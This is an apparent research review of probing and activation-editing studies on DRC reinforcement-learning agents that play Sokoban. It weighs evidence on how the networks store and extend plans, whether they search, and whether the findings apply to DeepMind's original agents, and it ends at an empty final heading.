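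The set of actions probably matters more. In DeepMind's game the penalty applies to every time step, so a no-op is penalised as much as a move. FAR.AI's closest retraining runs are those with a no-op penalty of 0.1, which also penalise the two equally. Equal penalties give an agent no reason to prefer waiting to pacing, but waiting is easier to learn because it takes one action and works on any square, whereas a cycle takes at least two moves in the right order and some free floor. The best guess is that the original agents delayed mainly by standing still and sometimes paced.

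Nobody has reported how often the original agents chose the no-op. Counting how often the Cambridge network stands still before its first push could provide a useful comparison, because that network also had the no-op as a fifth action and had the smaller penalty.

### Pacing as an explanation of DeepMind's result

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that pacing probably explains DeepMind's finding that extra thinking steps improve play. The argument would be that an agent that paces during training learns to use the extra time, and later does the same when an experimenter forces it to wait.

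Applying this argument to the original agents assumes that they paced, which is doubtful given their action set. The argument still holds if they stood still instead, and is in one respect stronger, because the no-ops that Guez and colleagues forced on the agents affect the network's memory in the same way as no-ops that an agent chooses. If the original agents often waited during training, the test only gave them more of something they had already learned to use.

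It also assumes that an agent has to practise delaying before it can benefit from extra time. That is less plausible, because ordinary play already trains the network to continue a computation from one move to the next.

The benefit from extra time may also cause pacing. Training can reinforce pacing only if pacing improves the agent's play, which requires a network that already does something useful with extra ticks. So at least a weak benefit has to come first. Pacing could then strengthen it, because an agent that delays more often gets more training on long computations.

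Knowing whether pacing or the benefit from thinking steps appeared first during training would help to separate these accounts. If cycles that thinking steps can replace became common only after the first 70 million training steps, by which time the benefit on medium levels was already large, pacing could not have produced that benefit. Counting cycles in saved copies of the network from this early period would show which came first in FAR.AI's agent, but not in DeepMind's.

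Videos of the original agents could show whether they paced. The captioned clips on the Guez and colleagues project page show two Atari games, Ms Pacman and Asteroids, not Sokoban. A single clip of an original agent circling before its first push would prove that it sometimes paced. Clips without a cycle would be weaker evidence that it did not. If an agent paced on 27% of medium levels, the most that FAR.AI's count allows, there would be about a 4% chance that ten randomly chosen clips all lacked a cycle. But DeepMind is unlikely to have chosen its clips at random, and a demonstration video is more likely to show confident play.

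Footage could also show an agent standing still, but a viewer could not tell a deliberate wait from a move into a wall. Video also could not show whether the delay improved the agent's plan. To test that, someone would have to replace the delay with thinking steps or prevent it, and then let the same agent finish the level.

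## Finding the plan inside the retrained networks

The behavioural tests do not show whether a DRC network stores future moves in its memory. The Cambridge and FAR.AI teams each looked for such moves in the memory layers of their own DRC(3,3) network, then edited the memory to see whether the agent's moves depended on what they had found.

### Reading future moves from the memory

Both teams used linear probes. At each square of the board, a memory layer's cell state holds 32 numbers, which together form a vector g. For every possible answer k, the probe has its own 32 weights $w_k$ and computes a score, called a logit:

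$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest logit. To train a probe, researchers run the agent and record its memory along with what it does later. They then adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the recorded behavior, leaving the agent's network unchanged.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square. The box direction is the way the agent will next push a box off the square. The agent direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. Each is either one of the four directions or "never". Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can label them until the level is over.

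Accuracy is a poor measure here because "never" is the right answer for most squares. Suppose the agent will push boxes off 8 of the 64 squares. A probe that always answers "never" is right 87.5% of the time without finding a single push. The F1 score avoids this problem by counting hits (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN) for a given answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Bush and colleagues calculated an F1 for each of the five answers and took the average. By that measure, the probe that always answers "never" would score about 19%.

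A probe can also score well by computing the answer itself. For example, a box next to an empty target will probably go onto that target, and a probe could learn this from the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. The probes trained on the memory did far better, although the scores appear only in a chart.

They also tried probes that read a 3x3 patch of squares instead of one. This helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly helped the memory probes, so the memory at a square already contains most of what the probe needs to predict that square's future. The single-square probe has only 160 weights, which gives it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It worked about equally well on all three layers and was tested on levels not used to train it.

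### Editing the plan in the Cambridge network

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information it finds. For example, the network might compute a box's likely direction as a by-product of some other calculation, with no effect on the agent's moves. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the information inside the network and check that the agent's moves change to match.

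Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's own weights to the memory at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the logit for answer k by $|w_k|^2$. If the network reads its plan from the same pattern as the probe, it should act as if k were part of the plan.

The experimenters built two sets of 200 levels in which the agent normally takes a short route but could take a longer one. The route leads the agent to the area with the boxes and targets in one set, and is the path along which it pushes a box to a target in the other. At every step, the experimenters added the "never" vector along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

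| Layer edited | Walking route, probe vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded too, though results varied widely between vectors. Any strong signal along the short route may disrupt the agent's approach to it, and the level offers one obvious alternative. The difference between probe and random vectors is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. For box routes, this difference grows from 25 percentage points in layer 1 to 76 in layer 3.

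In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better, which is harder to explain as disruption. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. The agent made this mistake on every level without thinking steps, but solved most of them with some. The experimenters then gave it no thinking steps and added a single direction vector, either for the agent to enter the corridor or for the box to go another way. With these edits, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed.

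In layer 2, vectors for the agent's direction worked well, while vectors for the box's direction did no better than random ones. In layer 3, the box vectors worked much better than the agent vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. That would explain this difference between layers, but they did not trace the connections that would detect the conflicts.

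### Editing the plan in the FAR AI network

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the layout of their probes from the Cambridge work, along with some of the facts to probe for. Their main probes read 192 numbers at each square, which are the cell states and outputs of all three layers. They trained and tested these probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

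Taufeeque and colleagues' box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%. This can't be compared with the Cambridge team's scores, because the teams used different levels and different ways of combining the answers into one F1 score. The Cambridge team, Bush and colleagues, tested their probes on ordinary Boxoban levels. They used simple toy levels only for their interventions, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the probes as tested on such levels too.

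To edit the FAR AI network, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations h by the smallest amount that would bring a probe's logit up to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction. Taking the dot product of both sides with p gives $h'\cdot p = \max(h\cdot p,\ \alpha)$, so the edit does nothing if the logit is already at least α. The Cambridge edit adds the same amount whatever the logit was. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits for the other answers to zero, and report that they needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

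The table gives their results, with one column added for comparison.

| Fact the probe reads | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Which target receives the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

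The average effect is the share of edits that the agent followed. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits to box directions tended to fail when the push would obviously ruin the level. They therefore also report a best-case effect, for which they try all three alternative directions and count a success if any of them works without obviously ruining the level.

Three tries would raise the score anyway. If each edit to a box direction had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work with probability

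$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 0.87$$

The last column repeats this calculation for each probe. All four best-case scores are close to the value in that column or slightly below it, so they add little to the averages. They neither support nor count against the observation about ruinous pushes.

An average of 49.3% is still a strong effect, because each edit was meant to replace the push the agent was about to make with a different one, on a hard level where many alternatives are bad. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only the square where the box stood, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually replaced a poor imposed plan with a better one.

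### Where the two networks agree and differ

Both networks store box directions square by square, and both act on them. They appear to differ most on agent directions.

| | Cambridge network | FAR AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that the probes read | Cell state, one layer at a time | Cell state and output, all layers together |
| Levels used to test the probes | Unfiltered validation levels | Hard levels |
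| Where the experimenters edited | Several squares along a route, repeatedly | One square |
| Levels used for the edits | 200 handmade levels of each type | Hard levels, about 24,000 cases |
| Success of box-direction edits | 56% to 81% | 49.3% |
| Success of agent-direction edits | 90% to 99% | 7.1% |

Test design probably explains most of the difference in the results for agent directions. In the Cambridge levels, the agent had to choose a walking route before it pushed anything. FAR.AI's cases came from throughout hard levels, including moments when the agent was pushing a box and the box's direction already determined its next move. Taufeeque and colleagues explain in *Path Channels* that the parts of the FAR.AI network that store agent moves affect its actions only when the agent is not pushing a box.

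A small test by Taufeeque and colleagues also supports this explanation. On a handmade level with two equally good walking routes, editing the agent direction determined which route the FAR AI agent took. The two networks may therefore use agent directions in much the same way. Making the same edits to the FAR AI network on levels like Cambridge's 200 walking levels would test this directly.

Other differences may come from the networks themselves. The Cambridge team read and edited the cell state, and the edits had strong effects. In the FAR AI network, the stored cell state matters much less than the output that each layer passes on. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored cell state with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the outputs, the network solved no levels. The Cambridge network may keep more of its plan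 in the cell state, although edits made there could have worked by changing the outputs.

The FAR.AI network also stores much of its plan one or two squares away from the squares it refers to. The Cambridge network seems to store its plan on the squares themselves, since probes trained on it gained little from reading neighbouring squares. The encoders might explain the difference, because FAR.AI's 4x4 filters, unlike Cambridge's 3x3 filters, have no central square and so tend to shift the picture slightly.

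### How the plan develops

In both networks, the decoded plan changes while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues gave the Cambridge agent five thinking steps on 1,000 levels and read its memory after each of the 15 ticks. F1 for both kinds of direction rose over those ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that F1 also rose in the FAR AI network, and that the chains of planned pushes starting at the boxes grew longer. The plan improved between the three ticks of a single step as well as from one step to the next.

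The probe's F1 depends on how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so a rising F1 shows that the plan is approaching its final form. The plan may not be improving, since the agent might settle on a bad plan and follow it. The higher solve rate after thinking steps is separate evidence that the final plan is often better than the earlier ones.

The plan can extend far ahead. Fifty steps in advance, the box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90% of the pushes that the FAR AI agent went on to make.

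Bush and colleagues also varied the corridor's length in levels like those described above, to measure how many thinking steps the agent needs when the relevant part of the level is further away. To solve at least half of the levels, the Cambridge agent needed no thinking steps with a corridor of 2 squares, two steps with 10 squares and three steps with 14. In the examples they show, the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor during the extra steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent's planned first move changed to keep the corridor open.

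This result links the gain from extra thinking steps to the decoded plan more closely than the overall solve rates do. If extra steps only let the memory settle, the number required would be unlikely to rise so regularly with corridor length.

The training results are weaker evidence for the same link. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each copy of the Cambridge network saved during training, because the labels depend on how that copy plays. The network began to benefit from extra thinking steps around the same time that the probes began to find plans in it. But many abilities improve together early in training, so the timing alone does not show that one causes the other.

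### How the FAR AI network builds a path

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the FAR AI network's weights directly. They inspected all 96 output channels in the three layers and found that many store moves that can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right.

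They counted 20 channels for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight represent the agent's immediate next move, eight mostly mark the positions of targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test this division, they erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Information carried in the path channels mattered more. On medium levels, erasing it lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels carried lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more than 37 path channels, they also repeated the test on 37 of them chosen at random, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

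Taufeeque and colleagues also compared direct edits of the channels with the earlier probe edits, counting an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probe, but the margins of error overlap, so this difference is not convincing. For agent moves, channel edits did much better, succeeding 53.2% of the time compared with 20.7% for the probe. They conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, and the agent results support this best.

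Their regressions also provide a check similar to Cambridge's raw-board probes. Features visible on the board, such as box and target positions, predicted every channel poorly, with correlations below 20%. Adding the moves that the agent and boxes would later make raised the average correlation for box channels to 66.4%.

A path begins when the encoder's filters detect a box or a target and raise the path channels' values on nearby squares. Filters in the memory layers then lengthen the path. Taufeeque and colleagues call these filters plan extension kernels. Their large weights lie to one side, so a high value at one square raises the value at the next square along. Forward kernels extend a path from a box in the direction of the push, and backward kernels extend one from a target towards squares that a box could come from.

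Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. These have smaller weights than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so a path tends to turn only when it can no longer go straight. Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, which stops the path there.

The same kernels can undo a path that runs into a wall. The negative value at the dead end spreads back along the path and weakens it, which allows another branch to grow. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20x20 level. When they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network's plan ran through the wall. In cases from 512 other levels, the same edit stopped the path from weakening 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

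Long-term channels mostly hold moves between 10 and 50 steps away, and short-term channels hold nearer ones. This separation is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, then moves to a short-term channel. Both teams' direction probes detect only the next push from each square, so they cannot show a second push planned for the same square.

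When two routes for the same box conflict, their short-term channels suppress each other at the square where the routes divide. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible after the first tick, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In saved copies from training, these connections had reached their final pattern by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the full run.

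This account also led to a successful prediction about larger boards. Plans fade as boards grow, because the kernels learned to cover only short distances in training. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25x25. With the original weights, it had failed beyond 15x15. Large increases made the plan unstable.

### Whether the networks search

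The teams agree that the networks form plans but disagree about whether the networks evaluate plans against one another. Part of the disagreement is about definitions.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. They conclude that the Cambridge network does all three, using a method that resembles parallel bidirectional search. Bidirectional search works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two paths meet. In the decoded plans, paths grow from several boxes and targets at the same time.

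Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is a set of examples in which a plan changes before the agent acts on it. In some, the first planned route is impossible because the agent can't get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaces it. In others, the plan sends two boxes to one target and then redirects one of them. The plan also usually changes when the experimenters add a wall across it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples shown.

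These examples come from handmade levels designed to make the plans easy to see, and Bush and colleagues do not report how often such corrections occur in ordinary play. They also do not identify anything in the memory that represents how good a plan is. The interventions are strong evidence that the Cambridge network uses its plan, but the claim that it evaluates plans depends much more on interpreting the examples.

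Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a network searches only if it generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. They report, with low confidence, that the FAR AI network does not do this. They had seen plans change over time but found no plans that existed at the same time, and no mechanism for choosing between them.

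They had also looked for the value of each plan, using probes that predict the network's own value estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate. But the number of squares the agent still had to cross almost determines the value, so a probe could have achieved this by counting them. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and their outputs showed no visible sign of separate values for different plans. Failing to find such values with a linear probe is weak evidence that they are absent.

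*Path Channels* revises part of this conclusion for the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues did find partial plans side by side, and a mechanism that chooses between them. They compare the strength of a path channel to a value function, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the stronger path. They also describe the kernels as part of a learned model of how moves change the board. The abstract calls the whole process a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", while the main text calls it bidirectional search.

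One of their own experiments shows a limit to the comparison with a value function. They started the network with two partly built paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both paths had two squares left to complete, the network settled on the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it settled on the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because the path channels represent the penalty for each step.

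It is therefore reasonable to say that the network searches, if search means extending alternatives, abandoning dead ends and keeping one path. The stricter definition requires the network to estimate the outcome of each complete plan and pick the best, and the evidence does not show that it does this. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. That label is less well supported than the account of how paths grow, because it depends on accepting path strength as a kind of value.

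The account is also incomplete for the hardest part of Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the network finds a route for one box, but they cannot yet explain what makes it switch from one box to another. They also don't trace how it would redirect a box when two are heading for the same target, as happens in the Cambridge examples. Solving a whole level depends on these choices, so they are a good place to look for stronger evidence of evaluation.

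### Other designs and other seeds

Smaller networks and networks without memory also contain readable plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on their DRC(1,1) and reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted nearby pushes well, but it predicted distant pushes less well than the DRC(3,3) probe did. The plan in DRC(1,1) grew longer and more accurate when the network was given thinking steps.

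For the ResNet, a similar probe reached 84.5% and predicted about 80% of pushes 50 steps ahead. This network has no memory between moves, so it recomputes its plan for every board and cannot gain from thinking steps. The plan improved through the early and middle layers of a single pass but did not improve from one move to the next.

The ResNet's score is almost as high as the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), but the two are not directly comparable because the ResNet probe used 1,024 numbers per square instead of 192 and was tested on medium levels instead of hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the plans in both the ResNet and DRC(1,1) as causal in their introduction, but the results they give for these two networks only measure how well a probe can read the plan.

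Even so, the ResNet result shows that a readable long-range plan is not unique to DRC networks and does not by itself explain why those networks benefit from extra time.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1), a ResNet, and a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, though they describe the Mini PacMan probing results as preliminary. Their main results all come from one trained DRC(3,3). The five seeds are for the probes, so the error bars do not show how much the results would vary between networks.

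FAR.AI has better evidence on that point. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method to label the channels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different seeds. They found 21 to 28 channels for box moves in each, compared with 31 in the main network. All four had long-term and short-term channels and similar plan extension kernels.

The automatic method's labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones imperfectly, with an F1 of 73.7% on the main network. The evidence for the winner-takes-all pattern is also slightly less uniform, since the text reports it in "most networks" and a caption reports it in all of them. The team compared channels and weights in the four extra networks but reported no edits to them. The results therefore support a shared way of storing and extending plans more firmly than they support identical effects on behaviour.

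### How independent the two studies are

The two networks were trained separately and differ in design, so their agreement on box directions is more informative than repeated tests of one network would be.

The research itself was less independent, because the teams shared an author and FAR.AI took its main probe targets from Cambridge. FAR.AI describes the two projects as concurrent, but both teams tested largely the same idea of what a plan would look like. If both networks also store plans in some other form, both teams' direction probes would probably miss them.

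However, the teams' shared hypothesis did not guarantee that their interventions would work. Editing box directions changed the agent's behaviour in both networks, even though the teams used different formulas and very different levels. *Path Channels* also relies less on the shared probes, because it follows the plan through the network's weights. But its FAR.AI researchers already expected to find box directions and analysed only FAR.AI's networks. A similar analysis of the Cambridge network's weights would test whether its paths grow, compete and disappear in the same way.

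## Deciding what can be said of DeepMind's agents

Researchers have found plans only inside retrained DRC networks, so any statement about plans inside the original agents is an inference. The more specific the statement, the riskier the inference. Three claims need separate treatment:

- The original agents held some representation of a plan and used it to choose their moves.
- They stored the plan as box directions, square by square.
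- They used the same channels and kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the FAR AI network.

Each claim adds detail to the one above it, so it cannot be more probable.

Taufeeque and colleagues give a usable definition for the least specific claim. They call a plan causally represented if it passes the two checks that both teams used. First, a simple model, such as a linear probe, can predict the agent's later actions from the network's activations. Second, editing the activations changes those actions as the model predicts. The definition does not specify where the network stores the plan or whether it compares the plan with alternatives. It requires only "sufficient accuracy", so researchers could disagree about a borderline network.

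### The argument for attribution

The case for extending the findings to DeepMind's agents has five steps:

1. The original agents and the retrained networks share a core architecture.
2. They learned almost the same task.
3. They behave alike in the tests that both have taken.
4. The FAR AI and Cambridge networks both contain plans that guide their moves, although they receive the board in different forms.
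5. The original agents therefore probably contained such plans too.

The architecture alone is a weak premise, because an untrained DRC has the same architecture but no plan. The architecture limits what a network can learn, but what it learns within those limits depends on training.

The shared task is a better reason to expect that the original agents planned in some way than that they used the same method as the retrained ones. A good solution in one version of the game is nearly always good in the others, so both sets of agents were under the same pressure to look ahead. But they could have learned to do it differently, because more than one method can solve a puzzle.

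Matching behaviour is limited evidence that two agents compute in the same way. FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) and its ResNet had equal solve rates at some points in training, despite their very different designs. The gain from thinking steps is more specific to networks that continue a computation, so it deserves a closer look.

The agreement between the FAR AI and Cambridge networks is the strongest part of the argument. If plans appeared only under a narrow choice of settings, at least one of these networks would probably lack them. On many settings where the two differ, such as $\lambda$, the no-op and the size of the memory grid, DeepMind's agents match one or the other. They differ from both mainly in their input, which was a picture made of sprites. Nobody has tested DeepMind's exact combination of settings.

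Even if the first four steps are sound, the conclusion also depends on the premise that networks trained in similar ways tend to learn similar solutions.

### Whether the thinking-step gain points to a plan

DeepMind measured the thinking-step gain on its own networks, so it is one of the few clues to what happened inside them. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often networks with plans show a gain than networks without plans:

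$$\frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{plan})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{no plan})}$$

If this ratio is close to 1, the gain says nothing about plans.

A network can have a plan without gaining from thinking steps, as FAR.AI's memoryless ResNet does. That does not weaken the inference for DeepMind's agents, which had memory and did gain. A network that gained from thinking steps without having a plan would weaken it, but no one has reported one.

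In the 50 copies of the Cambridge network that Bush and colleagues saved, the gain from extra thinking time became reliable only alongside plans that probes could read. This held for each of the three layers. Bush and colleagues also measured how much each copy's plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking. The copies that could improve their plans in this time also solved more levels with it. This links the gain to improvement in the plan as well as to its presence.

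These 50 copies all come from one training run, so they are not 50 independent cases. The measure of the gain may also be flawed. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues describe it as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps, which would leave out levels that it solves by default but fails with thinking steps. A beginner solves almost no levels with or without thinking steps, while a moderately good agent has many levels that it might solve on one attempt and fail on another. Such a count would therefore rise with general skill even if thinking did nothing useful.

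The size of the gain is a poor guide to the quality of the plan. In *Path Channels*, six thinking steps raise the solve rate of FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) on medium levels from 28.1% to 33.9%. DRC(3,3) gained less, although its plan is longer and more accurate. As a share of the levels each network failed without thinking steps, however, the net gain is about 8% for DRC(1,1) and 20% for DRC(3,3). DeepMind's gain of about 5 points therefore makes it more likely that the original agents used a plan, but it does not show how far ahead they planned or how they stored the plan.

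### How many networks are enough

Researchers have edited plans in two DRC(3,3) networks and looked for box-move channels in four more. All six had readable box moves. Whether six networks are enough to draw conclusions about DeepMind's agents depends on how reliably training produces this result.

Suppose that a share q of all training runs produces a network with readable box moves. The chance that n independent runs all do so is $q^n$. If we reject any value of q that makes this chance smaller than 5%, we are left with

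$$q \geq 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Networks examined, all with the feature | Lowest share of runs not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

By this standard, two networks are too few. A training process that produces a plan in only a quarter of runs could still have produced one in both. Six networks rule out a rate that low for readable box moves, but not for plans that the agent uses, because FAR.AI reported no edits to its four extra networks.

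The calculation is harsh because it leaves out any reason to expect the result, and there was one. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, and a DRC network has a patch of memory for each square. Bush and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the network would record future movements at individual squares, and their probes confirmed it. The same reasoning applies to the original agents because they had the same kind of memory.

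Training more seeds with the same recipe also cannot show whether the recipe matters. FAR.AI's five networks share an encoder, an output gate and a value of $\lambda$, so for this purpose they count as one case, and the Cambridge network counts as another.

### Whether networks trained alike learn alike

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups (adding hours on a clock face is a simple example). The networks all learned solutions from one family, which the researchers could describe mathematically. However, which of these solutions a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily.

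Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied clock-face addition itself and found less agreement. Small changes to the settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied larger systems, including image classifiers and medical models, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models by the same procedure, in some cases changing only the random seed. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble real use.

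The work on underspecification weakens the argument for attribution from matching solve rates, because two DRC networks could agree on Boxoban levels and differ on anything else. *The Clock and the Pizza* gives a reason to worry about differences between training recipes, such as FAR.AI's lower $\lambda$. *A Toy Model of Universality* gives a reason to expect agreement on the general method but disagreement on details. None of these studies involved an agent that learned to plan by trial and error, so they show what can happen but not how likely it is for DRC.

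The closest evidence for such agents is FAR.AI's comparison of its own five DRC(3,3) seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels automatically by checking how well each one predicted later moves.

| Kind of channel | Main network | Four other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 31 | 21 to 28 |
| Agent moves | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Of these, long-term | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Of these, short-term | 33 | 26 to 31 |

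All five networks have the same kinds of channel in different numbers, much as one would expect from *A Toy Model of Universality*. One seed has only two long-term channels, the kind that the main network uses when two pushes cross the same square. Two channels cannot store all four directions separately, so this seed may handle some of these cases differently.

The automatic method may also have missed some channels. In the main network, it found five long-term channels where labelling by hand found eight, but 31 box-move channels where labelling by hand found 20. The counts are therefore too rough to show small differences between seeds.

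The kernel comparison is similarly coarse, because it averages over many channels. Most individual kernels in the main network differ from the idealised pattern, usually by a shift or an extra square or two. Five networks could have matching averages and still differ in how their individual kernels work together.

### How far each claim holds

The original agents very likely used some plan. Every DRC network examined for a plan has contained one, and edits changed the behaviour of both of the main networks studied. The ResNet also has a readable plan, although its architecture differs from the FAR AI network's much more than DeepMind's DRC does. Networks that are skilled at Sokoban seem to have readable plans even when they are quite different from each other, so the smaller differences between DRC recipes are unlikely to remove the plan.

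The original agents probably also stored box directions square by square, though this is less certain. They had the same grid-shaped memory as the retrained DRC networks, which matters because how a network stores its plan depends on its architecture. In the ResNet, a probe reading the best single layer reached an F1 of only 63.9%, compared with 84.5% for all layers together, so the plan is spread over several layers.

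"Square by square" should allow for some spread across neighbouring squares. When Bush and colleagues let their box-direction probes read those squares too, the average F1 rose by about 1 point in layer 2 but by 6 or 7 points in layers 1 and 3. The FAR AI network shifts its plans by a square or two, and DeepMind's agents may have done the same, because their encoder also had even-sized filters.

The claim that DeepMind's agents have the same channels and kernels fails if taken literally. In the FAR AI network, channel 17 of the second layer stores downward pushes, but the number 17 is arbitrary. Swapping two channels, along with all the weights that connect to them, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Each layer's 32 channels could appear in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ orders, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

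Other details probably depend on the seed. Sokoban's rules are the same in every direction, but the FAR AI network has six channels for pushing boxes down and only three for pushing them up. When two routes are equally good, it tends to go down rather than right. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. There is no reason to expect DeepMind's networks to share these quirks.

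If DeepMind's printed equations are right, one part of FAR.AI's account cannot apply to the original agents, because their output gate is always positive. In FAR.AI's network, a path that runs into a wall starts to disappear when the output gate turns negative there. Another channel, which stores the agent's downward moves, gets its positive value by multiplying two negative numbers, one of which comes from the output gate. DeepMind's agents could still erase a path, but the negative signal would have to come from the cell state.

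A looser claim is more plausible, namely that the original agents had some channels for future moves and some filters that lengthened a path one square at a time. The architecture almost requires this kind of lengthening, because its filters are so small that any DRC that builds a route in its memory must extend it in short steps. The architecture does not require the network to extend paths from both ends, or to choose between routes by having them suppress each other. The evidence for those features comes from FAR.AI's five seeds and, for extension from both ends, also from the decoded plans in the Cambridge network.

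### How the papers word it

The papers often use the same name for a design and a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues write that they "interpret the best network from Guez et al.", and later that they "train an agent closely following the setup" of that paper. The first statement is correct if "network" means the DRC(3,3) design, but a reader could easily conclude that FAR.AI had examined DeepMind's weights.

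The abstract by Bush and colleagues combines the two meanings in one sentence, describing DRC as a "generic model-free agent introduced by Guez et al." that "uses learned concept representations to internally formulate plans". DeepMind introduced the design, but the learned concepts are in the network that Bush and colleagues trained. Elsewhere they write more carefully of "a Sokoban-playing DRC agent".

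Their broader claim, that model-free agents "can learn to plan", doesn't depend on whether the findings apply to DeepMind's agents, because one example of an agent that learned to plan is enough to support it. They also say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

Attribution matters more when a finding about a retrained network is used to explain DeepMind's results. Bush and colleagues suggest that bidirectional search may explain why DeepMind found DRC agents to rival specialised planning architectures. This is a reasonable possibility, but it assumes the original agents searched the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing "likely the correct explanation" for DeepMind's thinking-step result. This is too strong, since the original agents could probably stand still and no one has reported that they paced.

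Later papers also seem to have credited DeepMind's network with at least one number measured on a retrained one. In summarising DeepMind's findings, *Path Channels* gives an improvement of 4.7% when the network sees the first board ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise credit DeepMind with showing that six thinking steps add 4.7%. But Guez and colleagues reported only "about 5%", for up to ten steps. The 4.7% matches the gain from six steps in FAR AI's retrained network.

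Naming who trained the network avoids most of these problems.

| Loose wording | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| DRC plans. | Some DRC networks trained on Sokoban form plans and act on them. |
| DeepMind's agents contain plans. | DeepMind's agents behaved as though they planned, and retrained networks of the same design contain plans that guide their moves. |
| DeepMind's best network stores box directions. | DRC(3,3) networks trained by FAR.AI and by the Cambridge team store box directions. DeepMind's probably did too. |
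| DRC uses path channels and plan extension kernels. | Five DRC(3,3) networks that FAR.AI trained from different seeds have path channels and similar plan extension kernels. |
| Bidirectional search explains DeepMind's results. | Bidirectional search would help to explain DeepMind's results if its agents worked like the retrained ones. |

### Tests that would settle the question

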